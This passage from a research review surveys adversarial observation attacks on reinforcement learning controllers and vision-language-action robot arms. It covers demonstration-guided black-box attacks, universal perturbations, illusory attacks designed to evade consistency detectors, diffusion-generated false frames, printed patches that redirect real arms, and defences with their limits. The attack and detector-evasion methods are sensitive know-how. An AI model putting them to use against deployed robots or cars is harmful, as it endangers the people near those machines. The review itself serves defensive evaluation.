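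|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | no | no | no | no | no |
| MAD | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Maximum cost, maximum reward | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Substitute trained on the victim's answers | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Behaviour Imitation Attack | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Demonstration-guided attack | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The last attack uses 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour. The attacker also needs a matching simulator that gives the task reward, and must be able to read and alter the live observations. Preparation has three parts:

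1. Train a new agent in the simulator. Alongside it, train a scoring network to give low scores to states from the recordings and high scores to states that the new agent visits. The agent learns to earn reward while avoiding high scores.
2. Keep the finished agent as a substitute for the victim.
3. Train a third network on the recordings to predict the next observation from the current observation and action.

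During the attack, a 25-step version of PGD looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

score(predict(o, substitute(o + δ)))

where o is the true observation. The prediction starts from o, as in Zhang and colleagues' corrected critic attack, because the perturbation doesn't move the robot.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* tests the attack on four simulated car and drone tasks and one MetaDrive road. The next table gives the mean safety cost per episode on the car and drone tasks at ε = 0.10. An episode lasts at most 300 steps, and each step adds at most 1 to the safety cost. The means in the third column of figures come from 50 episodes, and the others come from 20.

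| Task | No attack | Random noise | Demonstration-guided | Same attack with the victim's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

Without the victim's gradients, the attack kept 96% of its effect on CarCircle but only 25% on DroneRun, where random noise did twice as much damage. The scoring network worked well on DroneRun when the attacker had the victim's gradients, so the substitute was probably what weakened the attack there. At twice the budget, the attack without gradients raised the DroneRun cost to 256. Across all five tasks, with three budgets each, it beat random noise in 12 of 15 cases, and in 7 of those 12 it also beat both attacks that use the victim's critics.

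The scoring network learns to separate recorded states from unrecorded ones, not safe states from unsafe ones. A simpler attack that only pushes the robot towards states unlike the recorded ones produced costs of up to 62.6 on CarCircle, 32.3 on CarRun and 17.8 on DroneCircle. Part of the damage may therefore come from taking the robot into unfamiliar states. The contrast with the attacker's own agent adds a good deal of damage on these three tasks.

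The recordings don't have to come from the victim. In 11 pairings of independently trained agents, the median cost with another agent's recordings was 1.03 times the cost with the victim's own. On CarRun, the victims broke the rules so rarely that their own recordings sometimes gave the attacker nothing useful. Recordings from another agent raised one victim's cost from 4.9 to 102.4. Keeping a robot's logs secret therefore doesn't protect it if somebody has published recordings of another robot doing the same task.

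The paper also compares attacks with and without the victim's gradients on a small wheeled robot. It measures the percentage of a run that the robot spends breaking speed or turning limits, or misses after leaving the track. When the attacks used the substitute instead of the victim's gradients, this percentage fell from 81.9% to 65.2% for the demonstration-guided attack and from 83.9% to 34.7% for MAD. MAD looks for any large change in the substitute's action, so it may depend more on details that the substitute gets wrong. The demonstration-guided attack's smaller drop could also be due to chance, since the test with gradients had only five runs.

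### One perturbation for every frame

An attacker who can't compute perturbations during play may still be able to prepare them in advance. One option is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every observation. CopyCAT prepares one mask per action.

Xiao and colleagues computed such a pattern from the average gradient over the first frames of an episode and added it to all later frames. In TORCS, the pattern did nearly as much damage with gradients estimated from queries as with the victim's real gradients, while a random pattern had little effect. Using only the 20% of early frames with the most varied Q-values reduced the number of queries needed. An attacker who watches 60 frames and uses 12 needs about 170,000 queries for the full estimate, which is made only once per episode.

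Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found that the white-box version was still too slow to use during play. It took 5.3 seconds to compute its pattern on a Pong DQN, whose game produces a frame every 0.017 seconds, so they moved the calculation to before the episode. Their attacker copies the victim's weights, records one episode, and keeps the states in which the Q-values strongly favour some actions. For each state where the current pattern doesn't yet change the action, the attacker finds the smallest addition that changes it, adds it to the pattern and clips the result to the budget. The attacker repeats this until the pattern changes the action in 95% of the states or a set number of rounds is reached.

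The table compares the attacks on DQN agents at ε = 0.01, about two and a half grey levels. The times are for Pong and the returns are means over ten episodes. UAP-S uses a different pattern for each of the four stacked frames, while UAP-O uses the same one for all four.

| Attack | Preparation | Time during play | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21 | 34 |
| FGSM, new for each input | none | 1.3 ms per input | −21 | 0 |
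| Average gradient, computed in each episode | none | 5.3 s per episode | −20 | 2.0 |
| Average gradient, computed in advance | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms per input | −21 | 0.5 |
| UAP-S | 36 s | 0.027 ms per input | −21 | 2.1 |
| UAP-O | 138 s | 0.027 ms per input | −19.8 | 4.0 |

The main advantage of a universal pattern over FGSM is that it is ready before the frame arrives, so the attacker only has to alter incoming images. FGSM needs the complete stack of frames before it can compute a perturbation. By then the older frames are already in the agent's memory, and the attacker would have to rewrite that memory to apply the result. Both methods are fast enough for live use.

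The method is less convincing for robots. Tekgul and colleagues attacked PPO agents on Walker2d and Humanoid by lowering the critic's value estimate V, but the attack needed a budget of about 0.2 to be effective. Like the earlier attack on V, it doesn't target the policy's action directly.

Game frames are also unusually alike. When Tekgul and colleagues tried the average-gradient method on a classifier of varied photographs, it changed at most 30% of the labels, while the published figure for the method behind UAP-S is 78%. In a game, one pattern can mislead a DQN in nearly every frame, so the directions in which the network is weak don't depend much on the particular screen. This may be one reason perturbations transfer between networks, since another network trained on the same screens is more likely to share a weakness common to all those screens than one specific to a single frame.

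## Can the attack be detected?

An attack can go unnoticed in three ways. A person comparing an altered image with the original may see no difference, an automatic detector may find nothing unusual in the input, or each frame may follow plausibly from the previous frame and the agent's last action. A small budget ε ensures, at most, that a person sees no difference in a single image, because it limits each observation's distance from the true one without taking earlier frames into account.

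Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second and reports its position 50 times a second, so each reading should be 2 cm further on than the last. An attacker adds 1 cm to one reading and subtracts 1 cm from the next. Each reading is only 1 cm off, but the two are now identical, so the robot seems to have stopped. This contradicts its speed sensor, which still shows 1 metre per second.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, tested the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues against a detector that had learned how four simulated control tasks normally behave. They set the detector to raise a false alarm in about 3% of normal episodes. Even at the smaller of the two attack budgets, the detector flagged 76% to 100% of attacked episodes. In cart-pole, it also flagged 87% of episodes under a weaker attack that lowered the return only from 500 to 485.

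Results on images are similar. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* tests two simple detectors on the Atari game Freeway. Both measure how much brightness would have to move, and how far, to turn one frame into the next. When attacks could change each pixel by at most one grey level, the detectors caught MinBest but missed PGD and PA-AD. When the limit was fifteen grey levels, they caught all three.

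### Detecting and repairing altered observations

Xiong and colleagues' defence first detects an altered observation and then tries to restore the original. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It learns from sequences of normal observations, so it reconstructs those well and attacked ones badly. If any number in the reconstruction differs from the corresponding number in the input by more than a threshold, the detector reports an attack.

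A second network, the denoiser, then replaces the observation with its estimate of the true one. Xiong and colleagues trained it on pairs of original and attacked observations, which they made by running the MAD and critic attacks on recorded ones. The policy doesn't change. Without an attack, the defended agents kept 91% to 100% of their usual return.

The table shows PPO agents under whichever of four attacks did the most damage to the defended agent. The l∞ budgets were 0.075 for Hopper, 0.1 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the rest.

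| Task | Strongest attack | Undefended, attacked | Defended, attacked | Defended, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | MAD | 271 | 2,615 | 3,201 |
| Walker2d | learned adversary | −38 | 1,393 | 3,980 |
| HalfCheetah | learned adversary | 833 | 3,765 | 7,634 |
| Ant | critic | −157 | 1,042 | 5,538 |
| Humanoid | enchanting | 396 | 1,695 | 4,429 |

The detector missed fewer than 4% of attacked observations in every test, yet the Ant agent lost about four fifths of its return. The remaining damage therefore probably comes from imperfect repairs rather than missed attacks.

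These attackers didn't know about the defence. Xiong and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about it and searched for perturbations that would survive the denoiser and keep the detector's reconstruction error low. This lowered the defended return by up to 28% in some cases but raised it by up to 63% in others. Where the return rose, the search for a better attack had failed, because an informed attacker could always have used the original attack. The denoiser and detector both contain random elements, which makes them harder to attack. The true worst-case return is probably lower than these tests suggest.

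A detector can also examine the policy's response instead of the observation. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) describes a detector that adds a little random noise to each observation and measures how much a loss computed from the policy changes. It flags the observation if the change is far from the average in normal play. If the loss were linear near the observation, the noise would raise it as often as it lowered it, so the average change would be the same with or without an attack. The method works fairly well in practice, so the loss must be curved, and the paper therefore develops a second detector that measures the curvature directly.

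A diffusion model can repair perturbed images. It learns to turn noisy images into clean ones, so it can remove an attacker's pattern along with other noise. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* tests two diffusion-based defences. DMBP uses recent frames to estimate the true current frame, and DP-DQN combines a diffusion denoiser with a cautious policy. Under PGD at one grey level, a PPO agent scored −21 on Pong without DMBP and 20.8 with it. On Freeway, DP-DQN still scored 29 under PGD at fifteen grey levels, compared with about 34 for an ordinary, unattacked agent.

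### Making the whole sequence look normal

Franzmeyer and colleagues design attacks to pass the test of consistency over time. Let P be the probability distribution over the victim's sequences of observations and actions without an attack, and P_ν the distribution under an attack ν. An illusory attack minimises the victim's return subject to

D_KL(P ‖ P_ν) ≤ ε_KL

The threshold ε_KL limits how well any statistical test can tell the two distributions apart. It is separate from the perturbation budget ε, so an individual observation may be far from the true one. If the divergence is zero, the attack is a "perfect" illusory attack, and a detector that has access to only these sequences can do no better than guess.

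Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step task that starts in state A a third of the time and in state B otherwise. If an attacker always swaps the two, the victim sees A two thirds of the time and can detect the attack over many episodes. A perfect illusory attacker always shows B when the state is A, but shows A only half the time when the state is B. The victim then sees A in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of episodes, the same as without an attack. This attack does less damage than constant swapping, lowering the victim's expected return from 1 to 1/6 rather than to 0.

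In longer tasks, the attacker can use the randomness of the starting state. In cart-pole, the pole is as likely to start leaning left as right, so the attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker shows the victim the mirror image of the true start. A pole leaning 1° to the left appears to lean 1° to the right.
2. The victim pushes the cart to correct the false lean.
3. The attacker feeds the same push into a simulator that started from the false state, and shows the victim the simulator's next state.
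4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat. The victim balances the simulated pole while its pushes knock over the real one.

After the first step, the true state no longer affects the observations. The method needs no training, but it needs an accurate simulator and complete control of the victim's inputs. Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume that the victim can't check its rewards during the attack.

A second kind of illusory attacker learns by reinforcement learning. It is penalized when an observation differs from the one predicted from the previous observation and action, and the penalty grows while the attack is too easy to detect. The table shows the detection rate and the victim's return at the larger budget of 0.2, except for the mirror attack, which has a budget of 1.

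| Task | No attack | Zhang and colleagues' adversary | Learned illusory attack | Mirror attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%, −189 | 100%, −1,387 | 3.6%, −980 | 3.0%, −1,205 |
| Cart-pole | 3.2%, 500 | 100%, 9 | 3.7%, 11 | 3.1%, 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%, 2,595 | 100%, −1,644 | 0%, −241 | 2.9%, 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8%, 958 | 95.6%, −762 | 1.6%, −261 | 3.1%, 679 |

The learned illusory attack did less damage than the ordinary adversary in every task, but the detector almost never caught it. Training it took 10 to 20 hours, compared with 6 to 12 for the ordinary adversary.

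The 0% detection rate on HalfCheetah is suspiciously low, because normal play would have set off about 31 false alarms in the 1,000 episodes that each result covers. The attacked episodes were apparently easier to predict than normal ones, so a detector that also looked for unusually predictable behaviour might catch them. Franzmeyer and colleagues also adjusted the attack to this detector's sensitivity, so a different detector might do better.

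Ten university students watched short videos of the pendulum and cart-pole and judged whether each system was the same as in a normal introductory video. They marked 81% of clips under the ordinary adversary as different, compared with 32% under the illusory attack and 34% of normal clips, so they could not tell illusory attacks from normal play. This is weak evidence that a trained operator would miss the attack too, because the study had only ten participants and the cart-pole clips were only ten frames long.

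### Changing what an image means

According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, illusory attacks don't scale to images. Its own attack, SHIFT, generates plausible false frames instead. The paper sets out four properties that a false frame could have:

- It is realistic if it is close to some state that the environment can produce.
- It changes the meaning if the nearest such state is not the true one.
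- It is aligned with history if it could follow from the frames the victim has already seen.
- It is faithful if the recent frames the victim has seen are close to the true ones.

SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history, so it might erase a pedestrian from an otherwise accurate image of the street. SHIFT-I generates each frame from the false frames the victim has already seen, so it can build up an imaginary journey in which the car has already passed the crossing. In both versions, an autoencoder helps keep the images realistic.

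The table shows average scores over ten runs when SHIFT attacked every frame seen by agents with diffusion defences.

| Environment | Ordinary DQN, no attack | DP-DQN, SHIFT-O | DP-DQN, SHIFT-I | DMBP, SHIFT-O | DMBP, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −20.6 | −21 | −14 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −116 | −303 | −185 | −302 |
| AirSim driving | 40.3 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

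The defences fail because a denoiser pulls an image towards the nearest plausible one, and SHIFT's image is already plausible. SHIFT-I did more damage in all eight comparisons, probably because DMBP uses recent frames to recover the true image and SHIFT-I has falsified those frames too.

The evidence that SHIFT is hard to detect is weaker. Both versions passed the two Freeway detectors, but so did PGD with a budget of one grey level. The detectors measure how much the picture changes between frames, not whether the change obeys the rules of the game. SHIFT's images also scored as more realistic than those of other attacks, but the score came from the same autoencoder that SHIFT uses to improve its images.

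A third test used DIRE, a method for recognising images made by diffusion models. It identified over 95% of ordinary generated frames but under 5% of SHIFT's. The classifier had not been trained on SHIFT's frames, and a defender with examples of them might do better.

SHIFT takes about 0.2 seconds to generate a frame on a desktop graphics card, ten times as long as PGD. The paper calls this feasible in real time, but an agent that makes 15 decisions a second would act three times while one frame was being generated. The attacker also needs the true state, the victim's policy and a clean copy of the environment.

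The paper describes a trilemma in which existing attacks achieve only two of three goals: changing the meaning, matching the history and staying faithful to the truth. This is partly unavoidable, because if the victim has seen only true frames and the environment is deterministic, only the true next frame fits the history. An attacker who wants to change the meaning must then either contradict the history, as SHIFT-O does when pedestrians vanish, or have falsified it earlier, as SHIFT-I does, though a single true frame would expose SHIFT-I.

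### Blur, brightness and rotation

Changes that could happen by accident can do as much damage as an optimised perturbation. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) altered the screens of five Atari games by changing their brightness and contrast, blurring, rotating, shifting or compressing them, or slightly changing their perspective. None of these methods uses the victim's network. In Pong, blurring the screen or shifting it by a pixel or two lowered the score to −21, the minimum, while a Carlini–Wagner perturbation lowered it to −20.8. In Riverraid, the agent scored 486 points after a perspective change that moved the corners by at most two pixels, compared with 1,168 under Carlini–Wagner.

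Korkmaz measured how visible the changes were with LPIPS, which compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures and roughly matches human judgements of similarity. By this measure, the changed image was closer to the original than the Carlini–Wagner image was in 27 of the 30 combinations of game and change.

Some of the changes are still obvious. In Riverraid, the contrast setting multiplies each pixel by 2.4 and subtracts 275, which turns every pixel below about 115 on the 0 to 255 scale black. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* says that people can easily see the 3° rotation used in Pong. The settings also differ from game to game, so an attacker may need trial and error to find them.

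Diffusion defences repair most of these changes. With DMBP, a Pong agent scored 20 on blurred screens, 17.8 on screens shifted by one pixel and 14.6 on screens rotated by 1°. After extra training on rotated and shifted images, it scored 20 even on screens rotated by 3°. The ball and paddles keep their relative positions, so the images still contain the information the agent needs.

### What a small norm does not measure

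Limiting perturbations to a small norm is only one way to define the attacker's permitted set B(s). Researchers use this limit partly to keep the attack hidden and partly to keep the true state recognisable, but it guarantees neither. A blurred Pong screen can have very different pixel values from the original and still show where the ball is. When a pole is almost upright, a 2° change in its observed angle can reverse the direction it seems to lean.

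It is more useful to ask whether a better observer could have acted correctly on the same inputs. DMBP's scores confirm that this is possible with blurred screens, so the failure there lies in the victim's network. In the mirror attack, the observations contain no information about the real pole after the first step, so a person at the controls would also fail. The damage in that case shows how much an attacker gains by controlling the sensors. Better training can't restore the missing information, but a second, independent sensor could. Franzmeyer and colleagues likewise call for protection in the hardware and in the system as a whole.

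SHIFT-O falls between these cases. A person shown only a single frame with the pedestrians erased would probably drive on, but someone watching the video would see them disappear and might brake. The DQN agents in those experiments received one frame at a time, so they could not detect the disappearance.

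## Do these attacks work on real cars and robots?

Most of the attacks described so far require access to the data that pass between the sensor and the network. An attacker without this access can still put something in front of the camera, such as a printed poster or a line of paint on the road. This has worked on real robot arms. In one test, a printed patch lowered an arm's success rate on a task from 72% to 12%. But that arm had learned by imitating people, and researchers tested the attacks on this section's two reinforcement learning driving policies only in simulators.

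Strictly speaking, an observation attack should leave the environment unchanged, and a poster adds an object to it. But the poster doesn't block or push anything, so it can change the outcome only through what the camera records.

### One pattern, many views

The attacker can't compute a new perturbation for each frame. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a roadside sign, and its camera takes 10 frames a second. Between 40 and 5 metres from the sign, the camera takes about 35 frames, and the sign grows to 8 times its original width in the image. One fixed pattern has to work in enough of those frames, from changing angles and in whatever light there is. Unlike a universal perturbation, the pattern doesn't stay on the same pixels.

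A physical pattern covers only a small part of the image, but the attacker can change that part as much as the printer allows. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), for example, limits the patch's area but not its colours. In the linear example from earlier, changing all 28,224 inputs by 0.001 shifted the score by 0.28. Changing only 5% of them by 0.5 each would shift it by about 7. Real networks aren't linear over such large changes, but the example shows why a small area needn't make an attack weak.

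The pattern also has to work after it is printed and captured by a camera, which rules out the faintest perturbations. Patches are much more robust to such changes. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested patches in simulation, where the attacked robot failed 81.0% of its tasks on average. It still failed 79.2% when the camera images were JPEG-compressed and 80.2% when they were blurred.

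The biggest obstacle to these attacks may be that the policy keeps correcting its errors. If a pattern makes a car steer left in one frame, the next frame shows the car too far to the left, and the policy steers back. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, saw this in a simulated car and attribute its recovery to training runs that started from randomly shifted positions. Wang and colleagues found short, tightly constrained robot arm movements harder to disrupt, because the robot could correct small deviations before the task ended.

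### Optimising for many views and whole journeys

To make a pattern work in varied conditions, attackers use a method called expectation over transformation. They choose the pattern p that minimises the average loss

E[L(s, p, ξ)]

where s is a random scene, ξ is a random change to the pattern's appearance, such as a rotation or dimmer light, and L is lower the more the pattern disturbs the victim. Suppose pattern A shifts a car's steering by 10° in bright sun but has no effect at dusk or in rain, while pattern B shifts it by 5° in all three. The average is 3.3° for A and 5° for B, so the method prefers B.

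Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, vary a patch's rotation, brightness and contrast in this way. They also calculate how the patch would look in each scene from two cameras, one overlooking the table and one on the robot's wrist, and hide any part behind an object.

Averaging over separate scenes ignores the fact that the victim's response to one scene determines the next. Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, therefore optimise over a stretch of driving. Like the enchanting attack of Lin and colleagues, theirs has a target image, which shows the car where the attacker wants it to be. They look for the pattern that minimises

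Σ ‖oₜ − o_target‖², summed over the time steps t = 1, …, T

where oₜ is the view at step t with the pattern left out. To get a gradient, they train a network to predict the next view from the current view and the victim's action. The gradient can then run from the predicted view back through the action to the pattern. The sum rewards patterns that bring the car to the target early and keep it there.

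Other attacks address the same problem differently. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) runs the robot with the current patch, then recomputes the desired actions for the states the robot reaches. *Tex3D* (2026) puts its patterns on the surfaces of objects the robot handles and prioritises the frames that most affect the robot's behaviour.

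### Driving in simulators

The least realistic of the driving tests uses CarRacing, a simple game in which the agent sees its car and the track from above. Buddareddygari and colleagues trained the victim with an actor-critic algorithm and gave the attacker the victim's weights. The pattern is a fixed 25-by-30-pixel grey rectangle beside the track. Over 25 time steps, it drew the car off its normal path to the target location on a straight, a left turn and a right turn, although the car ended up facing a slightly different direction than in the target image.

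The victim's reward over those steps fell by 18% on the straight and by 32% on each turn. Random patterns of the same size did not reduce the reward on the straight or the left turn and reduced it by 11% on the right turn, so optimising the pattern made the attack stronger. The pattern also needed strong contrast. On the straight, the attack worked best when each pixel could change by up to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.1, the pattern changed the victim's actions no more than the random ones did.

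The attack weakened when the researchers moved the rectangle partly out of view. It also weakened when they extended the attack from 25 to 30 steps, because the car had passed the rectangle by then. A view from above makes the attack easier, since the rectangle hardly changes size as the car approaches.

Boloor and colleagues used CARLA, a 3D driving simulator with realistic roads, lighting and weather. They painted black lines resembling skid marks on the simulated road, and searched for positions and angles that would make the car leave its lane or crash. They ran the simulator with one set of lines, measured the effect, and used the results so far to choose the next set, so the search needed no gradients.

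They focused on a driving model trained to imitate people, which steers using a front camera. The table gives the share of 600 simulated runs in which each fault occurred. A run can count in more than one column.

| Manoeuvre | Entered the opposite lane | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight road | 77.3% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Right turn | 100% | 99.2% | 95.2% |

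These percentages come from a search that kept refining its lines for the same manoeuvre. They show how easily the search found harmful patterns but don't measure how often one pattern would cause a crash in changing traffic.

The results also depended on what the search maximised. For the results in the table, it maximised the total absolute difference between the attacked and normal steering angles. Maximising the sum of the steering angles worked much worse, because a swerve of 10° and a correction of −10° cancel out. With that measure, the car collided in only 9.5% of the right-turn runs.

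Boloor and colleagues then tried to make the car take a different exit at a junction without committing any fault. They succeeded in 25.9% of attempts to make a right-turning car go straight and 1.4% of attempts to make it turn left. They never made a car that was going straight turn left. As in the earlier steering experiments, making the car behave in a chosen way was harder than making it fail.

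The parts of the image that activated the network most strongly suggest why the painted lines worked. In a normal right turn, these parts followed the double yellow line, and the car steered right. With the painted lines in view, the strongest activations were on those lines, and the car steered left. The pattern of activations resembled the one for a kerb in an ordinary left turn, so the network had probably mistaken the paint for a kerb.

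CARLA also comes with a driver trained by A3C, and the lines misled it more easily than they misled the imitation-trained driver. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes policies more fragile, because the A3C driver was already worse at driving in unfamiliar conditions and the two networks had little in common beyond their use of camera images.

Recent research on attacks against complete self-driving systems is still sparse. *AD²* (2026) notes that most studies attack one module, such as the object detector, and don't measure what happens to the car. It tests end-to-end driving systems under black-box attacks on their perception, in a closed loop where each output affects the next input, and describes earlier work of this kind as very limited.

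At least one report involves a real car. *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* (2020) cites an IEEE Spectrum article on how three small stickers on a road could make Tesla's Autopilot steer into the oncoming lane. This is weak evidence about policies trained by reinforcement learning, because Autopilot is a commercial driver-assistance system with many components.

### Robots that follow written instructions

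Research on physical attacks is now most active on vision-language-action models, which are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot", and output robot motions. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) was an early study of patches against these models in both digital and physical settings.

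Later studies attack models such as OpenVLA and π₀, which learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by maximising a reward. These attacks are therefore evidence about policies that choose a sequence of actions, but not about reinforcement learning specifically.

Liu and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Three of the five models they attacked are world action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The patch measures 25 cm by 25 cm and lies under an object the robot has to move. They optimised it on the first model in the table and used it unchanged on the other four. Each figure is the success rate over 400 runs.

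| Victim | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π₀ | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

The patch transferred well. π₀ lost 67 percentage points to a patch the researchers made without any information from π₀, slightly more than FastWAM lost to a patch designed for it.

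The random pattern lowered FastWAM's score by 33 points, more than half the drop caused by the optimised patch, but lowered LaWAM's by only 7. A large square of unfamiliar colours under an object can disrupt a robot's behaviour even if nobody has optimised it, so an experiment without this control exaggerates the attacker's skill.

The patch's position also mattered. When the same optimised patch lay at one of three other places on the table, FastWAM still succeeded in 73% to 86% of runs, more often than with a random pattern under the object.

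Liu and colleagues could also move the patch to choose which object the robot failed to handle. In six tasks with two objects, they put the patch under the second one. The five models together completed only 7 of 300 runs, but in 265 of the 293 failures the robot handled the first object correctly. The patch seems to interfere with what the robot does near it rather than disable the robot altogether.

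A patch of random-looking colours would be easy to spot in a workplace. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, use a diffusion model to generate patches that look like ordinary pictures. Their black-box attacker can query the victim model but sees only the actions it outputs. In simulation, the robot policy OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch, 39.5% with an ordinary picture as the patch, and 86.0% with the black-box attack. The attack used about 205,000 queries per patch, which is practical for someone with a copy of the model but probably not for someone querying a robot while it works.

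### Tests on real arms

Several groups have printed their patches and tested them against physical robots. The table lists the tests with published counts or rates and includes one digital patch for comparison.

| Robot arm and task | Attack | Trials per condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROKAE, put a bottle into a pot | printed patch | 50 | success fell from 72% to 12% |
| ROKAE, move a toy between bowls | printed patch | 50 | success fell from 58% to 8% |
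| PiPER, average of three tasks | printed patch | 100 | success fell from 72% to 23% |
| SO-101, pick up a toy bee | printed patch | 15 | picked up a watch instead in 8 trials |
| AgileX Piper, three tasks | digital patch | 10 | no successes in any task |

The first two results come from Wang and colleagues, who attacked OpenVLA. Their attacker needs internal information from the model, including its attention maps, which show which parts of an image the model relates to each word of the instruction. But the attacker sees only the start of a task, up to the first 40 frames in the simulated tests. The method puts the patch where attention is highest, then optimises it to shift the model's attention away from the objects in the instruction and bend the arm's path.

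Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. Printing it would take longer, so a real attacker would probably have to target a task the robot repeats.

On the ROKAE arm, the patch was 18 cm wide and roughly faced a camera above the workspace. Successes fell from about 36 in 50 trials to 6, which is far too large a drop to be chance. But Wang and colleagues didn't test a random printed pattern on the arm, so it is unknown how much of the drop came from the optimised design. The simulated results suggest that a random pattern would account for some of the drop but not most.

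*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the PiPER result in a test of a defence. After additional training against such attacks, the robot succeeded in 65% of trials when attacked with the same printed patch.

The SO-101 test in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* is the most ambitious because the attack had to make the robot do a specific wrong task. The robot was always told to pick up the bee, but with the new attack's patch on the wall, it picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an older attack. With so few trials, two equally good attacks would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. The experiment is good evidence that a printed patch can redirect a robot, but not that the new attack does this better than the older one.

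Han and colleagues tested a printed patch on a Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when the researchers removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. They give no success rates for this test. Liu and colleagues also report that their printed patches disrupted a real robot.

The digital patch in the last row comes from *PASA-KV* (2026), which tested it on a real robot. Software pasted the patch into the images from the robot's head camera, always at the same pixels. The patch was therefore never tested against printing, a change of angle or an arm moving in front of it. Although a physical robot failed, this attack belongs with those that require access to the data stream.

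### From the laboratory to the field

Six of these studies used a real robot arm, and five of them printed the patch. The cameras were close to the workspace, the patches were large, and in the ROKAE test the patch faced the camera. A car's camera would see a patch at speed, from a distance and in all weather. The CARLA and CarRacing results include no physical trials, and success with printed patches on a table doesn't show that the attacks would work on a real car.

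Other sensors may help, depending on how the system uses them. In the *PASA-KV* test, the robot's wrist camera recorded an unaltered view, but the robot still failed every time. Evidently, a single network that merges several inputs can act on the false one. A system that checks its sensors against each other might do better. For example, a laser scanner should detect no kerb where the CARLA driver's network apparently did, because paint has no height. Boloor and colleagues had switched the scanner off because their drivers used only the camera.

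A separate planning layer could also limit the damage, for example by rejecting any path that leaves the road. But it could pass on an error if the map or list of objects it receives is already wrong. The CARLA driving policies turned images directly into steering commands, so their crash rates don't apply to cars with a planning layer.

There is even less physical evidence for attacks on reinforcement learning. The CarRacing and A3C driving agents ran only in simulation. The demonstration-guided study comes closer to a field test because it used a small wheeled robot, but the attacker altered the robot's observations directly instead of placing a pattern in its surroundings.

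The results on imitation-trained arms are still relevant because, after training, imitation and reinforcement learning policies are both fixed networks that turn images into actions, and those actions affect the next image they receive. The two may differ in how well they recover from mistakes. Demonstrations mostly show tasks going well, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error also practises in the bad states that its own mistakes lead to. Testing whether that practice helps against a printed patch would require experiments that use the same robot and the same patch for both kinds of policy.

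Researchers ran all of these experiments on their own robots or with the owner's cooperation. The experiments show that a printed pattern can make some real robots fail, but they can't show whether anyone has used one against a working car or robot outside research, or how often such an attempt would succeed.

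## How well do agents trained to resist attacks hold up?

A defence that looks strong under one attack can look weak under another. A Hopper agent trained with SA-PPO, a defence from 2020, gets a return of 2,652 under the MAD attack, which pushes the agent's actions as far as possible from the original ones. Under a learned adversary with the same perturbation budget, its return is only 1,076.

### Three ways to train a more robust agent

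The simplest defence is to attack the agent during training, so that it learns from altered observations. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried this with PPO, using the attack that looks for the observation with the lowest V, and the agents learned poorly. When half of the training steps were attacked, the Hopper agent scored only 174 when tested without an attack, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO. DQN agents trained with attacks on half of the frames learned to play, scoring 10.1 in Pong and 22,944 in RoadRunner, but PGD at one grey level still reduced these scores to −21 and 14.

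A second defence penalises the agent for changing its action when the observation changes within the budget. SA-PPO looks for the permitted observation that moves the action furthest from the original, and adds half of the quantity that MAD maximises to the training loss. Each update therefore contains a MAD-style search, and training reduces its effect. SA-DQN does the same for discrete actions. Its penalty for a state is

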